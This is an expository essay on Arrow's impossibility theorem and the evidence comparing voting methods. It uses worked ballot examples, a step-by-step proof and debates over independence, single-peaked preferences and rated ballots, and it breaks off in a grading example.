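# Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and the Evidence on Which Voting Method Works Best

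## Ballots, counting rules and how they can disagree

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a collective decision. The economist Kenneth Arrow published it in 1950 and received the Nobel Prize in economics in 1972. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts that he worked it out as a graduate student. The theorem concerns procedures that combine individual rankings of some alternatives into a group ranking. Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives, no such procedure can meet a short list of mild-sounding conditions, such as respecting unanimous preferences and having no dictator, for every possible set of rankings.

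Arrow showed that no way of combining rankings is free of faults, but not how often the faults occur in real elections, how much harm they do, or whether some methods have far fewer of them than others. Anyone choosing a voting method for a city or a club needs to know these things. Researchers have studied them using further theorems, computer simulations, archives of real ballots, surveys, experiments and the records of places that changed their rules.

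A voting method consists of a ballot and a procedure that turns the ballots into a winner or a ranking. On the simplest ballot, the voter chooses one candidate. On a ranked ballot, the voter puts the candidates in order. On a rated ballot, the voter gives each candidate a separate score, grade or approval. Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023) point out in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction* that a ranked ballot doesn't show whether a voter's second choice is almost as good as the favorite or almost as bad as the last choice. A rated ballot does, provided that one voter's 4 out of 5 means roughly the same as another's.

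### One hundred voters, three winners

The full list of all voters' preferences in one election is a profile. Here is one with 100 voters and three candidates.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 25 | B | C | A |
| 35 | C | B | A |

Suppose everyone votes sincerely. Under plurality, each voter names one candidate and whoever gets the most votes wins. A wins with 40 votes to C's 35 and B's 25, although 60 of the 100 voters like A least. Plurality is by far the most common method, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*.

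Instant-runoff voting, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting, works in rounds. If nobody has a majority of first choices, the candidate with the fewest drops out and those ballots pass to their next choice. This repeats until someone has a majority. Suppose 100 voters give A 40 first choices, C 35 and B 25. B drops out, all 25 of B's ballots go to C, and C beats A by 60 to 40.

Condorcet methods compare candidates two at a time, counting each voter for whichever of the two they rank higher. B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35. A candidate who beats every other candidate in these comparisons is a Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who advocated pairwise majority voting in a 1785 essay. A Condorcet method is any method that elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, so all of them elect B.

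The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet. Each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below them, so with three candidates the points are 2, 1 and 0. B gets 125 points, C 95 and A 80.

Counting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots even when nobody miscounts or votes insincerely and the margins are not close. The American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections* gives an example with 55 ballots in which five procedures produce five different winners. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) notes a similar disagreement in a real election, the 2009 mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont, where the plurality, instant-runoff and Borda winners were three different people.

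The methods disagree because they use different parts of the same ballots. Plurality counts only first choices. Instant-runoff voting counts a voter's second choice only after the first choice has been eliminated. All 40 of A's supporters prefer B to C, but A survives to the final round, so that preference never counts. With three candidates, instant-runoff voting can miss a Condorcet winner only in this way, by eliminating that candidate in the first round for having the fewest first choices. A Condorcet winner who reached the final round would win it.

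The eliminated candidate is often a moderate with a rival on each side, so the effect is called "center squeeze". In the interview *Politics is so much worse* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Aaron Hamlin, then head of a nonprofit that campaigns for approval voting, gave the 1991 race for governor of Louisiana as an example. Louisiana sent the top two candidates from a first round into a runoff, which works much like instant-runoff voting when there are three main contenders. Polls suggested that the moderate incumbent, Buddy Roemer, would have beaten either rival head to head, but he came third. Voters then had to choose between Edwin Edwards, already notorious for corruption, and David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader.

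### Spoilers

Removing B from the 100-voter election changes the plurality result. B's 25 supporters move to C, who then beats A by 60 to 40. B is therefore a spoiler, a losing candidate whose presence changes who wins. C is also a spoiler, because without C, C's 35 supporters would move to B, who would also beat A. The best-known American case is Florida in the 2000 presidential election. Balinski and Laraki, in *Judge: Don't Vote!*, argue that most of Ralph Nader's 97,488 votes there would otherwise have gone to Al Gore, who lost the state by 537 votes, and with it the presidency.

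Instant-runoff voting, which its supporters often present as the cure for spoilers, stops B from handing the election to A on this profile. But it makes A a spoiler, because B would beat C by 65 to 35 if A were removed. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) found a spoiler in a real instant-runoff count. Nick Begich, a Republican, had the fewest first choices (53,810) and was eliminated, and Mary Peltola, a Democrat, then beat Sarah Palin, the other Republican, by 91,266 to 86,026. The ballots show Begich ahead of Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and ahead of Palin by a much wider margin, so he would have won if Palin had not run. Unlike in the 100-voter profile, plurality would have elected the same winner as instant-runoff, because Peltola also led on first choices. Graham-Squire and McCune knew of only two earlier American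 ranked-choice elections with a spoiler.

The Borda count also has spoilers. In one of Condorcet's examples, there are 81 voters: 30 rank A>B>C, 1 ranks A>C>B, 29 rank B>A>C, 10 rank B>C>A, 10 rank C>A>B and 1 ranks C>B>A. B wins the Borda count with 109 points to A's 101 and C's 33. Yet A beats B head to head, 41 to 40, so A would win if C withdrew.

### Condorcet cycles

Comparing candidates in pairs looks like the natural way out. If a Condorcet winner exists, no loser can spoil the result, because the winner still beats everybody who remains. The trouble, which Condorcet himself discovered, is that there may not be one. Three voters are enough to show it:

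| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. Whichever candidate wins, two of the three voters prefer the same other candidate.

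A Condorcet method therefore needs a fallback for elections with no Condorcet winner. Black's procedure uses the Borda count. Smith/minimax, which Wolk and colleagues simulate, narrows the field to the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it, then elects the member whose worst defeat is the narrowest. *BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 American ranked-choice elections, which suggests that the fallback seldom matters in political elections.

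Cycles are also part of the old argument about whether a Condorcet winner should always win. The mathematician Donald Saari says not always, and cites Condorcet's example of 81 voters. Thirty of them form a perfect cycle, with ten voters for each ranking in the table above, and three more form a cycle in the opposite direction. Saari holds that these groups cancel out because they treat all three candidates alike. Of the remaining 48 voters, 28 rank B>A>C and 20 rank A>B>C, so he considers B, the Borda winner, the right choice. Defenders of Condorcet reply that A would beat any other candidate in a one-on-one majority vote, so a majority could always object to B. Theorists have not settled the question.

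### Rated ballots

Approval voting is the simplest rated method. Each voter marks any number of candidates, and the one with the most marks wins. The 100 voters' rankings don't determine who would win under this method. If everyone approves only their favorite, A wins with 40. If C's 35 supporters also approve B, B wins with 60. If B's 25 supporters also approve C, C wins with 60. All these ballots are sincere, meaning that no voter approves a candidate without also approving everyone they like better. Theorists still argue over whether this flexibility is a strength or a weakness.

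A lot depends on where voters draw the line between candidates they support and those they don't, and the wording of the question can move that line. Balinski and Laraki cite polls taken in March 2007, a month before the first round of the French presidential election. In these polls, 36% of respondents said they personally wished Ségolène Royal to win, while 53% said they could vote for her.

Other rated methods use finer scales. Under score voting, the candidate with the highest average score wins. STAR, short for "score then automatic runoff", uses scores from 0 to 5. The two candidates with the highest totals go into a runoff, where each ballot counts as one full vote for whichever finalist it scores higher. Majority judgment elects the candidate with the highest median grade, which is the middle one when a candidate's grades are put in order. Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory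 of measuring, electing, and ranking*, proposed using words for the grades, from "Exceptional" down to "Incompetent", reasoning that voters share an understanding of words but not of bare numbers. If two candidates tie, one median grade is removed from each and their medians are compared again.

These methods can disagree just as ranked ones do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, five voters grade three candidates from 0 to 4.

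| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Median | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Score voting elects A and majority judgment elects B. With the same scores, STAR puts A and C in the runoff, and C wins it by three votes to two. C is also the Condorcet winner.

The third voter can benefit from strategic voting, which means casting a ballot that misstates one's preferences to get a better result. If this voter raises C from 3 to 4 and lowers A from 2 to 1, C's average rises to 2.6, A's falls to 2.4, and C, the voter's favorite, wins. The same change does not change the medians, which is a large part of Balinski and Laraki's case for using them. But majority judgment is also vulnerable to strategic voting. If the third voter gives A a 4, A's median rises to 4 and A wins instead of B, the candidate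 this voter likes least.

### Two standards for comparing methods

Much of the theory of voting, including Arrow's theorem, tests methods against pass/fail criteria, which are properties a method must have on every possible profile. The Condorcet criterion requires a method to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Monotonicity requires that moving the winner up on some ballots never cause that candidate to lose. One counterexample is enough to show that a method fails a criterion, so the 100-voter profile shows that plurality and instant-runoff voting both fail the Condorcet criterion.

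Proofs that a voting method meets or fails a criterion have the advantage of needing no assumptions about how people vote. But a method that goes wrong once in a million elections gets the same "fail" as one that goes wrong in half of them. Desirable criteria can also conflict. Wolk and colleagues discuss two: a voter should never gain by rating a favorite below the maximum, and supporting a second candidate should never hurt the first. They report that no method yet proposed satisfies both with more than two candidates, unless it leaves part of the outcome to chance.

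They would rather ask "how problematic is this pathology on average?" Answering that requires a large supply of elections and a measure of how good each result was. Wolk and colleagues simulate the elections by computer, since real ones are too few and seldom reveal who voted strategically. Their measure is voter satisfaction efficiency, on which a randomly drawn winner scores 0% and the candidate with the highest total benefit to voters scores 100%. The main weakness is that the simulated electorate may not resemble any real one. Wolk also runs the Equal Vote Coalition, which advocates for some of the methods compared.

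Showing that a fault can happen and measuring how often it happens can give very different impressions of a voting method. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, give an example with 19 voters, of whom 6 rank A>B>C, 8 rank B>C>A, 4 rank C>A>B and 1 ranks C>B>A. Instant-runoff voting removes C and elects A by 10 to 9, although A has the lowest Borda score. McCune and Wilson then estimated how often instant-runoff voting elects the weakest of three candidates, using four definitions of "weakest" and several ways of generating voters. Most of the estimates were between 0% and 5%. When "weakest" meant the candidate with the lowest total benefit to voters, the estimates exceeded 20% in some models that place voters and candidates as points in a space of issues.

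## What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow proved that every possible method of combining rankings can produce a fault. Condorcet, Borda and their successors had studied the properties of particular methods. Arrow instead listed properties that a method ought to have and asked which methods have all of them.

Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) starts from the observation that capitalist democracies make collective choices both by voting and through the market. The alternatives in his theorem can therefore be policies or distributions of income as well as candidates. His book *Social Choice and Individual Values* followed in 1951. For the 1963 edition, he left the text unchanged, added a commentary, and restated his conditions in what became the standard form.

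### Rankings go in, a ranking comes out

Arrow assumed a fixed set X of alternatives and a fixed, finite list of voters, numbered 1 to n. Each voter i has a preference ordering Rᵢ, where x Rᵢ y means that voter i likes x at least as much as y, and x Pᵢ y means that voter i strictly prefers x to y. The ordering must be connected, so that the voter can compare any two alternatives. It must also be transitive, so that a voter who likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, likes x at least as much as z. Ties are allowed.

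Arrow's term "social welfare function" refers to a procedure, f, that takes a profile and returns a relation R among the alternatives, the group's preference. P is the strict part of R. "The group prefers x to y" means only that f puts x above y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* caution against taking this phrase to mean that groups have desires of their own.

The procedure uses only the order in which each voter ranks the alternatives. Arrow left out strength of preference because he saw no meaningful way to compare it between people. He also wanted a procedure that people could choose before anyone knew the voters' preferences, so it has to handle every possible profile, meaning every combination of voters' rankings. With three alternatives there are 13 possible rankings, counting ties, so three voters can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles.

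### The five conditions

In the table, R* is the group's preference for a second profile, ⟨R₁*, …, Rₙ*⟩.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The procedure gives a result for every possible profile. | f applies to every list ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ of orderings of X |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. | R is connected and transitive |
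| Weak Pareto | If every voter strictly prefers x to y, so does the group. | If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no voter whose strict preferences the group always shares. | There is no k such that, for every profile and all x and y, x Pₖ y implies x P y |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ordering of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y. | If Rᵢ and Rᵢ* agree on {x, y} for every i, then R and R* agree on {x, y} |

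Independence is the hardest condition to grasp. Take the three voters of Condorcet's cycle, who rank A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B. Suppose they change their minds about B and now rank B>A>C, C>A>B and B>C>A. Voter 1 still prefers A to C, and voters 2 and 3 still prefer C to A. Independence requires the group to order A and C the same way before and after the change.

The economist James Buchanan objected to social ordering in 1954, complaining that Arrow had transferred a standard of individual rationality to groups. Arrow later replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a group with consistent preferences reaches the same choice by whatever path it takes. When preferences form a cycle, the choice can depend on the path. In Condorcet's example, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A chair who puts two alternatives to a vote and then pits the winner against the third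 can get any result by choosing the order. If A meets B first, C wins. If B meets C first, A wins, and if C meets A first, B wins.

In Arrow's theorem, a dictator is a voter whose preferences match the outcome on every profile, including those where everybody else wants the opposite. Agreeing with the outcome of one election does not make someone a dictator.

Arrow's theorem is that no social welfare function satisfies all five conditions when there are three or more alternatives and a finite number of voters. With only two alternatives and at least two voters, majority voting satisfies all five, because a cycle is possible only with three or more alternatives.

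### A proof

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) gives a proof that a reader can check without special training. It assumes that f satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship and then shows that some voter is a dictator. A, B and C stand for any three different alternatives, and there may be more.

1. Suppose every voter puts B either strictly first or strictly last, in any mixture. Then the group must also put B strictly first or strictly last. If it did not, there would be two other alternatives, A and C, with A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C in the group's ranking. Let every voter now move C above A, leaving B where it is. Because B sits at one end of each voter's ranking, nobody's ordering of A and B changes, and neither does anybody's ordering of B and C. By independence, the group still has A at least as high as B and B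 at least as high as C. By transitivity it has A at least as high as C. But every voter now strictly prefers C to A, so by weak Pareto the group must too, which is a contradiction.

2. Start from a profile in which every voter puts B last. By weak Pareto, the group puts B last. Go through the voters in order and let each one move B from last place to first, changing nothing else. Once everyone has done so, the group puts B first, again by weak Pareto. At every stage each voter has B first or last, so by step 1 the group does as well. Some voter's move must therefore be the first to lift B from the bottom of the group's ranking, and it lifts B straight to the top. Call this voter the pivot. Profile I is the profile just before the pivot's move, and profile II is the one just after.

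3. The pivot is a dictator over every pair that does not include B. Take any profile at all in which the pivot strictly prefers A to C. Change it into profile III by moving only B: to first place for every voter before the pivot, to last place for every voter after the pivot, and to a place between A and C for the pivot. Every voter now orders A and B as in profile I, where the group put B last. By independence, the group puts A above B in profile III. Every voter also orders B and C as in profile II, where the group put B first, so the group puts B above C. By transitivity it puts A above C. Nobody's ordering of A and C changed when B moved, so by independence the group also puts A above C in the profile we started from.

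4. The pivot is a dictator over pairs that include B, too. Take the pair A and B. Repeating the first three steps with C in the place of B produces a voter who is a dictator over every pair without C, and so over A and B. This voter must be the pivot. Between profiles I and II the group's ordering of A and B reversed, yet only the pivot's ranking changed. If anyone else dictated over A and B, the group would have followed that person's unchanged ordering both times. Since A could be any alternative other than B, the pivot is a dictator over all pairs.

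| Profile | Voters before the pivot | The pivot | Voters after the pivot | The group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | B first | B last | B last | B last |
| II | B first | B first | B last | B first |
| III | B first | A above B above C | B last | A above B above C |

The proof needs unrestricted domain because each step applies f to an invented profile, which is valid only if f has to handle every profile. Step 2 also needs a finite number of voters because it goes through them one at a time.

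Arrow's own proof took a group of voters who could together decide an issue and shrank it until one person remained. D'Antoni's *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (2024) takes a route closer to Condorcet's and assumes that no voter is indifferent between two alternatives. Independence then means that a rule decides each pair only by how the voters split on it. With three voters, only eight such rules respect unanimity and treat all pairs alike, as any rule that never produces a cycle must. Three of them are dictatorships. The others are majority rule, a "minority rule" that sides with the smaller camp, and three rules that reverse one particular voter's preference unless all three agree.

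D'Antoni found a profile that produces a cycle for each of the five non-dictatorial rules. For majority rule, that profile is Condorcet's. For the rule that reverses voter 1, let the rankings be C>B>A, B>C>A and C>A>B. Voter 1 prefers B to A and C to B, and another voter disagrees each time, so the group prefers A to B and B to C. Everyone prefers C to A, so the group does too, completing a cycle. Checking every rule soon becomes impractical, since there are 128 rules for four voters and more than two billion for six. D'Antoni instead proved that a cycle-producing profile exists for any number of voters. Livson and Prokopenko later extended the result to rankings with ties, as Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026) note in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*.

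### Which condition each method fails

The Borda count fails independence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one voter ranks A>B>C>D and two rank B>A>C>D. Each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it, so B has 8 points and A has 7. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, giving A>C>D>B, B drops to 6 and A wins with 7. The group's ordering of A and B has reversed even though no voter changed their own ordering of the two. The first voter, whose favorite is A, also benefits from casting this insincere ballot.

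Arrow's conditions apply to complete rankings, but plurality and instant-runoff voting only produce a winner, so they must first be extended to rank all the candidates. The mathematics magazine Plus ranks plurality candidates by their number of first choices. In the 100-voter election of the previous section, that puts A (40) above C (35) and B (25). If B's 25 supporters, who prefer C to A, move B from first place to last, C has 60 first choices and ranks above A. Independence fails again, because no voter changed their preference between A and C. Plurality can also violate weak Pareto, because two candidates with no first choices tie even if everyone prefers one to the other.

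For instant-runoff voting, the natural ranking is the reverse of the order of elimination. In the same election, B is eliminated first and C then beats A, so C ranks above B. Suppose A's 40 supporters now move A from first place to last, so that their ballots read B>C>A. B then has 65 first choices and wins, so B ranks above C even though no voter has changed their ordering of the two.

Under all three of these methods, ranking a candidate last on every ballot has the same effect on the other candidates as removing that candidate. Every spoiler effect, including Sarah Palin's in Alaska's 2022 special election, is therefore also a failure of independence. A failure of independence doesn't always involve a spoiler, since it may change only the order of the losers.

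Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence because the count for A against C doesn't depend on how voters rank B. It also satisfies weak Pareto and non-dictatorship. It fails the social ordering condition, as Condorcet's cycle shows.

Condorcet methods use a fallback rule to resolve cycles, but this makes them violate independence. With the earlier rankings B>A>C, C>A>B and B>C>A, majorities prefer B to C, B to A and C to A. These majorities form a consistent ranking, B>C>A, so a method that follows consistent majorities has to put C above A. Independence would then force it to put C above A in Condorcet's cycle too, because each voter there orders A and C as before. Similar arguments force it to put A above B and B above C, which recreates the cycle.

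### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't show how often a bad profile will occur, because the proof doesn't depend on whether one ever does. Three voters with strict rankings of three candidates can produce 216 profiles, of which only 12 give a majority cycle. That proportion doesn't predict how often cycles occur in real elections, because real voters don't choose their rankings at random.

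Arrow's theorem also doesn't measure how much harm a violation does. A method violates independence if moving another candidate on the ballots can swap the candidates in fifth and sixth place, or if it can put the most disliked candidate in office.

Voting methods that fail Arrow's conditions are not all equally bad. The Borda count and a dictatorship each violate only one of the five conditions, independence and non-dictatorship respectively, but few people would consider them equally good. In 2016 the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business asked its panel of economists whether a perfect voting system exists. They unanimously said that none does, and several cited Arrow. But 86% also agreed that plurality has a clear defect when three or more candidates run, and José Scheinkman of Princeton thought some alternatives could do better. Oliver Hart, another panelist, credited Arrow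 with showing that "no voting system can aggregate preferences perfectly", which slightly overstates the result because the theorem covers only ranked ballots.

At the age of 86, Arrow described his result modestly: "All I proved is that all can work badly at times." He added that most voting systems would not work badly all of the time (McKenna, 2008, *Vote of no confidence*, New Scientist).

### Is there a popular will?

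William Riker, an American political scientist, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). *Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding 2006) reconstructs his argument. Different methods can pick different winners from the same preferences, and no method meets all of Arrow's conditions. Riker inferred that none of those winners can be identified as the people's true choice. He called election results "arbitrary", meaning that they reflect the method as much as the preferences, not that they are random.

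Riker argued that even if a community agrees on one voting method, its results cannot be treated as the people's will. Voters can misstate their preferences, and whoever sets the agenda can steer the result, so nobody can tell whether a given outcome reflects what voters sincerely want. He still defended democracy because it lets voters remove bad rulers. Good rulers may sometimes lose too, but the threat of removal works as long as bad ones are more likely to lose.

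Gerry Mackie attacked both halves of this argument in *Democracy Defended* (2003). Against the half that relies on Arrow, he argued that a reasonable method may violate independence, and he made a case for the Borda count. Against the half about manipulation, he examined the historical cases that Riker and his followers had collected, about a dozen from nearly 3,000 years of politics. In each he found that the manipulation had not happened or that the evidence for it was very weak. He also pointed out that Riker was inconsistent, because showing that somebody manipulated a vote required knowing what the voters really preferred, which Riker claimed nobody could know.

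Dowding considers the work on manipulation the best part of Mackie's book, though he notes that Mackie set aside one good case, in which the researchers Charles Plott and Michael Levine steered a flying club's choice of aircraft. He sides with Riker on the theory. Mackie may prefer the Borda count and others a Condorcet method, but no test independent of every voting method shows which result is correct.

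That much seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than "there is no popular will". Riker's argument applies only where the methods disagree. If a majority of voters rank the same candidate first, plurality, instant-runoff voting and every Condorcet method elect that candidate, and the result hardly seems arbitrary. With only two candidates, Arrow's conditions don't conflict. Dowding replies on Riker's behalf that some person or process narrowed the field to two, and voters might have preferred someone who never got on the ballot. This is a legitimate objection to how candidates are nominated, but it doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem.

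### Independence when the third candidate is on the ballot

Much of this dispute depends on whether independence is a fair requirement. Arrow gave surprisingly little support for it. In 1951 he argued that if a candidate dies after the polls close, the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on what voters thought of the dead one. But that example changes which candidates are available and keeps the voters' rankings fixed, whereas Arrow's condition compares different sets of rankings of the same candidates. The philosopher Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused these two principles, a charge that Georges Bordes and Nicolaus Tideman later disputed. The difference has little practical effect for methods, such as the Borda count, that treat a withdrawn candidate like one whom everybody ranks last.

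The principle in the dead-candidate story is contraction consistency: someone who picks one option from a menu should still pick it after an option they rejected disappears. Mackie suspected that people accept Arrow's condition because they confuse it with contraction consistency, which he also doubted. In his example, taken from Arrow, a woman ranks Cold War above Hot War and Hot War above Disarmament because she thinks disarming would mean surrender. If Hot War became impossible, she would prefer Disarmament to Cold War. Dowding replies that she is consistent, because disarming without the threat of war is a different option from disarming under it. Arrow's condition is stronger than contraction consistency and applies to groups, and Dowding thinks individual rationality is no guide for groups.

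Arrow's second argument, in 1963, was that society can observe preferences only among the options open to it. This would justify ignoring what Americans in 2000 thought of Abraham Lincoln. Mackie objects that Ralph Nader was on the ballot that year. Nader wasn't irrelevant in the ordinary sense of the word, and voters' opinions of him were as easy to observe as their opinions of Al Gore and George W. Bush. Yet independence forbids using their opinions of Nader to decide whether the country preferred Gore to Bush.

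Mackie's example of a reception shows how such information might be useful. Nine guests must share one drink. Five come from a business school and rank beer first and coffee second, followed by water, tea, milk and pop. Four come from a law school and differ only in putting coffee ahead of beer. Beer beats coffee by five votes to four, and by 41 points to 40 under the Borda count. If four teetotal theologians who rank coffee first and beer last replace the lawyers, the vote between beer and coffee is still five to four, so independence requires the same result, and the theologians have nothing to drink. The Borda count switches to coffee, by 40 points to 25.

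The Borda count depends on how many other drinks voters rank between beer and coffee, and so on which drinks are listed. It doesn't measure how much the theologians mind beer, though most people will feel that it does. Dowding shows this by adding wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The business school ranks them all just below beer and above coffee, while the theologians put them below beer, at the very bottom. Beer now wins by 61 points to 56, although nobody's opinion of beer or coffee has changed and the theologians still can't drink beer. The theologians can make coffee win again by insincerely reversing their order of the five alcoholic drinks, which puts beer last on their ballots and cuts its score to 45, against 56 for coffee.

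This is the practical argument for independence. The political scientist Iain McLean warned that without the condition, a method suffers "gross manipulability". Arrow didn't argue this way when he presented the theorem, and theorists took strategic voting seriously only afterwards. But complaints that the Borda count could be manipulated are much older. Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was meant for honest people, and two medieval advocates of the same method, Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, wanted voters to swear an oath first.

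So the third candidate's position on a ballot is relevant evidence, as Mackie maintains, but poor evidence of how strongly a voter feels. Rated ballots let voters report that strength directly. Dowding doubts that any ordinary vote is the right way to protect people like the theologians, and would give them a right to a drink they can accept, whatever the majority prefers.

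## Ways around the theorem and what each assumes

Arrow's theorem does not apply if a voting rule may break one of his conditions, or if ballots record more than a ranking of the candidates. Some of these changes gain very little. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that a rule can meet the other conditions if ties need not be consistent, so that A may tie with B and B with C while A beats C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard then proved that every such rule gives power to an oligarchy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Society adopts any preference that all the oligarchs share, and any one of them can veto a preference opposed to their own.

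Restricting which preferences voters may have, asking voters for ratings, and weakening independence have all proved more useful, but each works only if a particular assumption about voters is true.

### Preferences along one line

The economist Duncan Black found in 1948 that majority rule works well when voters' preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options can be placed in one order, the same for everyone, so that each voter has a favorite point and likes the options less and less in either direction away from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with three bears choosing how hot to make a shared pot of porridge. Papa ranks hot>warm>cold, Mama ranks cold>warm>hot, and Baby ranks warm>hot>cold. The bears disagree about which porridge is best, but all three have single-peaked preferences when the options are ordered by temperature.

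Black proved that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, majority comparisons always produce a ranking. At the top is the favorite of the median voter, the one in the middle when voters are ordered by their favorites. Suppose M is the median voter's favorite and X is any option to its right. Everyone whose favorite is M or lies to the left of M prefers M to X, because their preferences are single-peaked and X is further away in the same direction. These voters are a majority, so M beats X. The same argument works for options on the left, so M beats everything. If M is removed, preferences among the remaining options are still single-peaked, so a new median favorite beats all of those. Repeating this step ranks every option without a cycle.

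Preferences in the 100-voter election from the first section are also single-peaked, with the candidates in the order A, B, C. The median voter favors B, the Condorcet winner, but B loses under both plurality and instant-runoff voting. Majority comparisons, and so Condorcet methods, work when preferences are single-peaked, but other methods can still fail to elect the median voter's favorite.

With an even number of voters, exact ties can make the majority ranking inconsistent. If one voter ranks C>A>B and another ranks B>C>A, then A ties with B and B ties with C, yet both voters prefer C to A. The economist Hervé Moulin's "phantom voter", an extra ballot that never changes, removes the problem by making the total odd. Exact ties are rare in a large electorate.

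The key assumption is that a single line can represent the positions of all voters and candidates. Suppose instead that an election depends on two issues, taxes and policing, with positions on each running from 0 to 4, and that every voter prefers the nearest candidate. Candidate A stands at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (2, 4). The table gives each voter's squared distance from each candidate.

| Voter | Position | A | B | C | Ranking |
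|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 9 | 17 | A>B>C |
| 2 | (4, 1) | 17 | 1 | 13 | B>C>A |
| 3 | (1, 3) | 10 | 18 | 2 | C>A>B |

These rankings produce Condorcet's cycle. When three candidates stand on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. Here each candidate is somebody's last choice, so no ordering of the candidates makes every voter's preferences single-peaked. A candidate who took the median position on each issue, 1 on taxes and 1 on policing, could also be beaten. A candidate at (1.5, 0) would win by two votes to one, being closer to voters 1 and 2.

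Black's condition is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding cycles. If two of three voters have the same ranking, for example, majority rule reproduces it whatever the third voter's ranking is. So the rarity of cycles in American ranked-choice elections doesn't prove that American voters think along one dimension. Some political theorists hope that discussion can bring preferences closer to meeting Black's condition, by leading people to agree on what an issue is about even if they still disagree about the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Christian List and colleagues reported evidence in 2013 that deliberation sometimes has this effect.

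### Rated ballots

Arrow's proof depends on voters submitting only rankings. Voters could instead grade each candidate on a shared scale, and the group could rank candidates by their median grades. Arrow's conditions carry over with small changes. Independence now requires that the group's ordering of two candidates depend only on the grades voters give those two.

With an odd number of voters, at least three, the median meets every condition. Every possible set of grades gives each candidate a median, and medians on one scale always form a ranking, perhaps with ties. If every voter grades A above B, A's median is higher. Independence holds because each median depends only on that candidate's own grades. There is no dictator, because if one voter grades A above B and all the others give the same two grades in reverse, B's median is higher. Balinski and Laraki extended this result to majority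 judgment. Averages also meet the conditions, so the way around the theorem comes from the richer ballot, not from any special property of the median.

Arrow agreed that grading was "not included in my theorem" in *Interview with Dr. Kenneth Arrow*, recorded in October 2012 by the Center for Election Science, which promotes approval voting. He was "a little inclined to think" that scoring candidates in three or four classes was probably the best method, despite his worries about manipulation, and he found approval voting too coarse. Advocates of score voting reported this under the headline *Nobelist Ken Arrow now endorses Score Voting*, which is stronger than what he said.

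Letting voters score candidates with numbers doesn't by itself remove the impossibility. Sen proved in 1970 that it still holds if each voter has a numerical utility for every candidate but nobody can compare one voter's utilities with another's. Each voter's scale then has its own arbitrary zero and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. A voter who reports 10 for A and 0 for B could equally well report 6 and 5, by dividing by ten and adding five, and any pair of numbers with A ahead can be converted into any other such pair. Independence allows the group to use only the numbers for A and B when ranking those two, so it learns only which one each voter prefers, which a ranking already shows. Balinski and Laraki proved a similar result for grades when voters don't share a common language for them.

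Ratings therefore help only if one voter's gap of five points means roughly the same as another's. The economist Eric Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, doubts that anyone can check this. An experimenter can test whether someone prefers A to B by offering both and seeing which the person takes, but no such test exists for strength of preference. Choices between lotteries come closest, but they measure attitudes to risk.

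Balinski and Laraki reply that a grade isn't a utility. A judge may dislike a wine and still grade it highly on its merits. Their political example is the French presidential election of 2002. Left-wing voters would have hated to see Jacques Chirac beat the Socialist Lionel Jospin but were delighted when he beat the far-right Jean-Marie Le Pen. Their satisfaction with a Chirac victory depended on his opponent, but they would probably have graded him "Acceptable" or "Poor" against anybody.

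Even grades of merit can mislead if people apply them differently. Morreau's *Grading in Groups* gives an example in which two teachers mark the same two students. Mr. Easy requires only 60% for a B, while Ms. Measly requires 85% and gives a D for scores as high as 65%.

| Student | Mr. Easy | Ms. Measly | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 63%, a B | 88%, a B | 75.5% |
| Jill | 89%, a B | 64%, a D | 76.5% |

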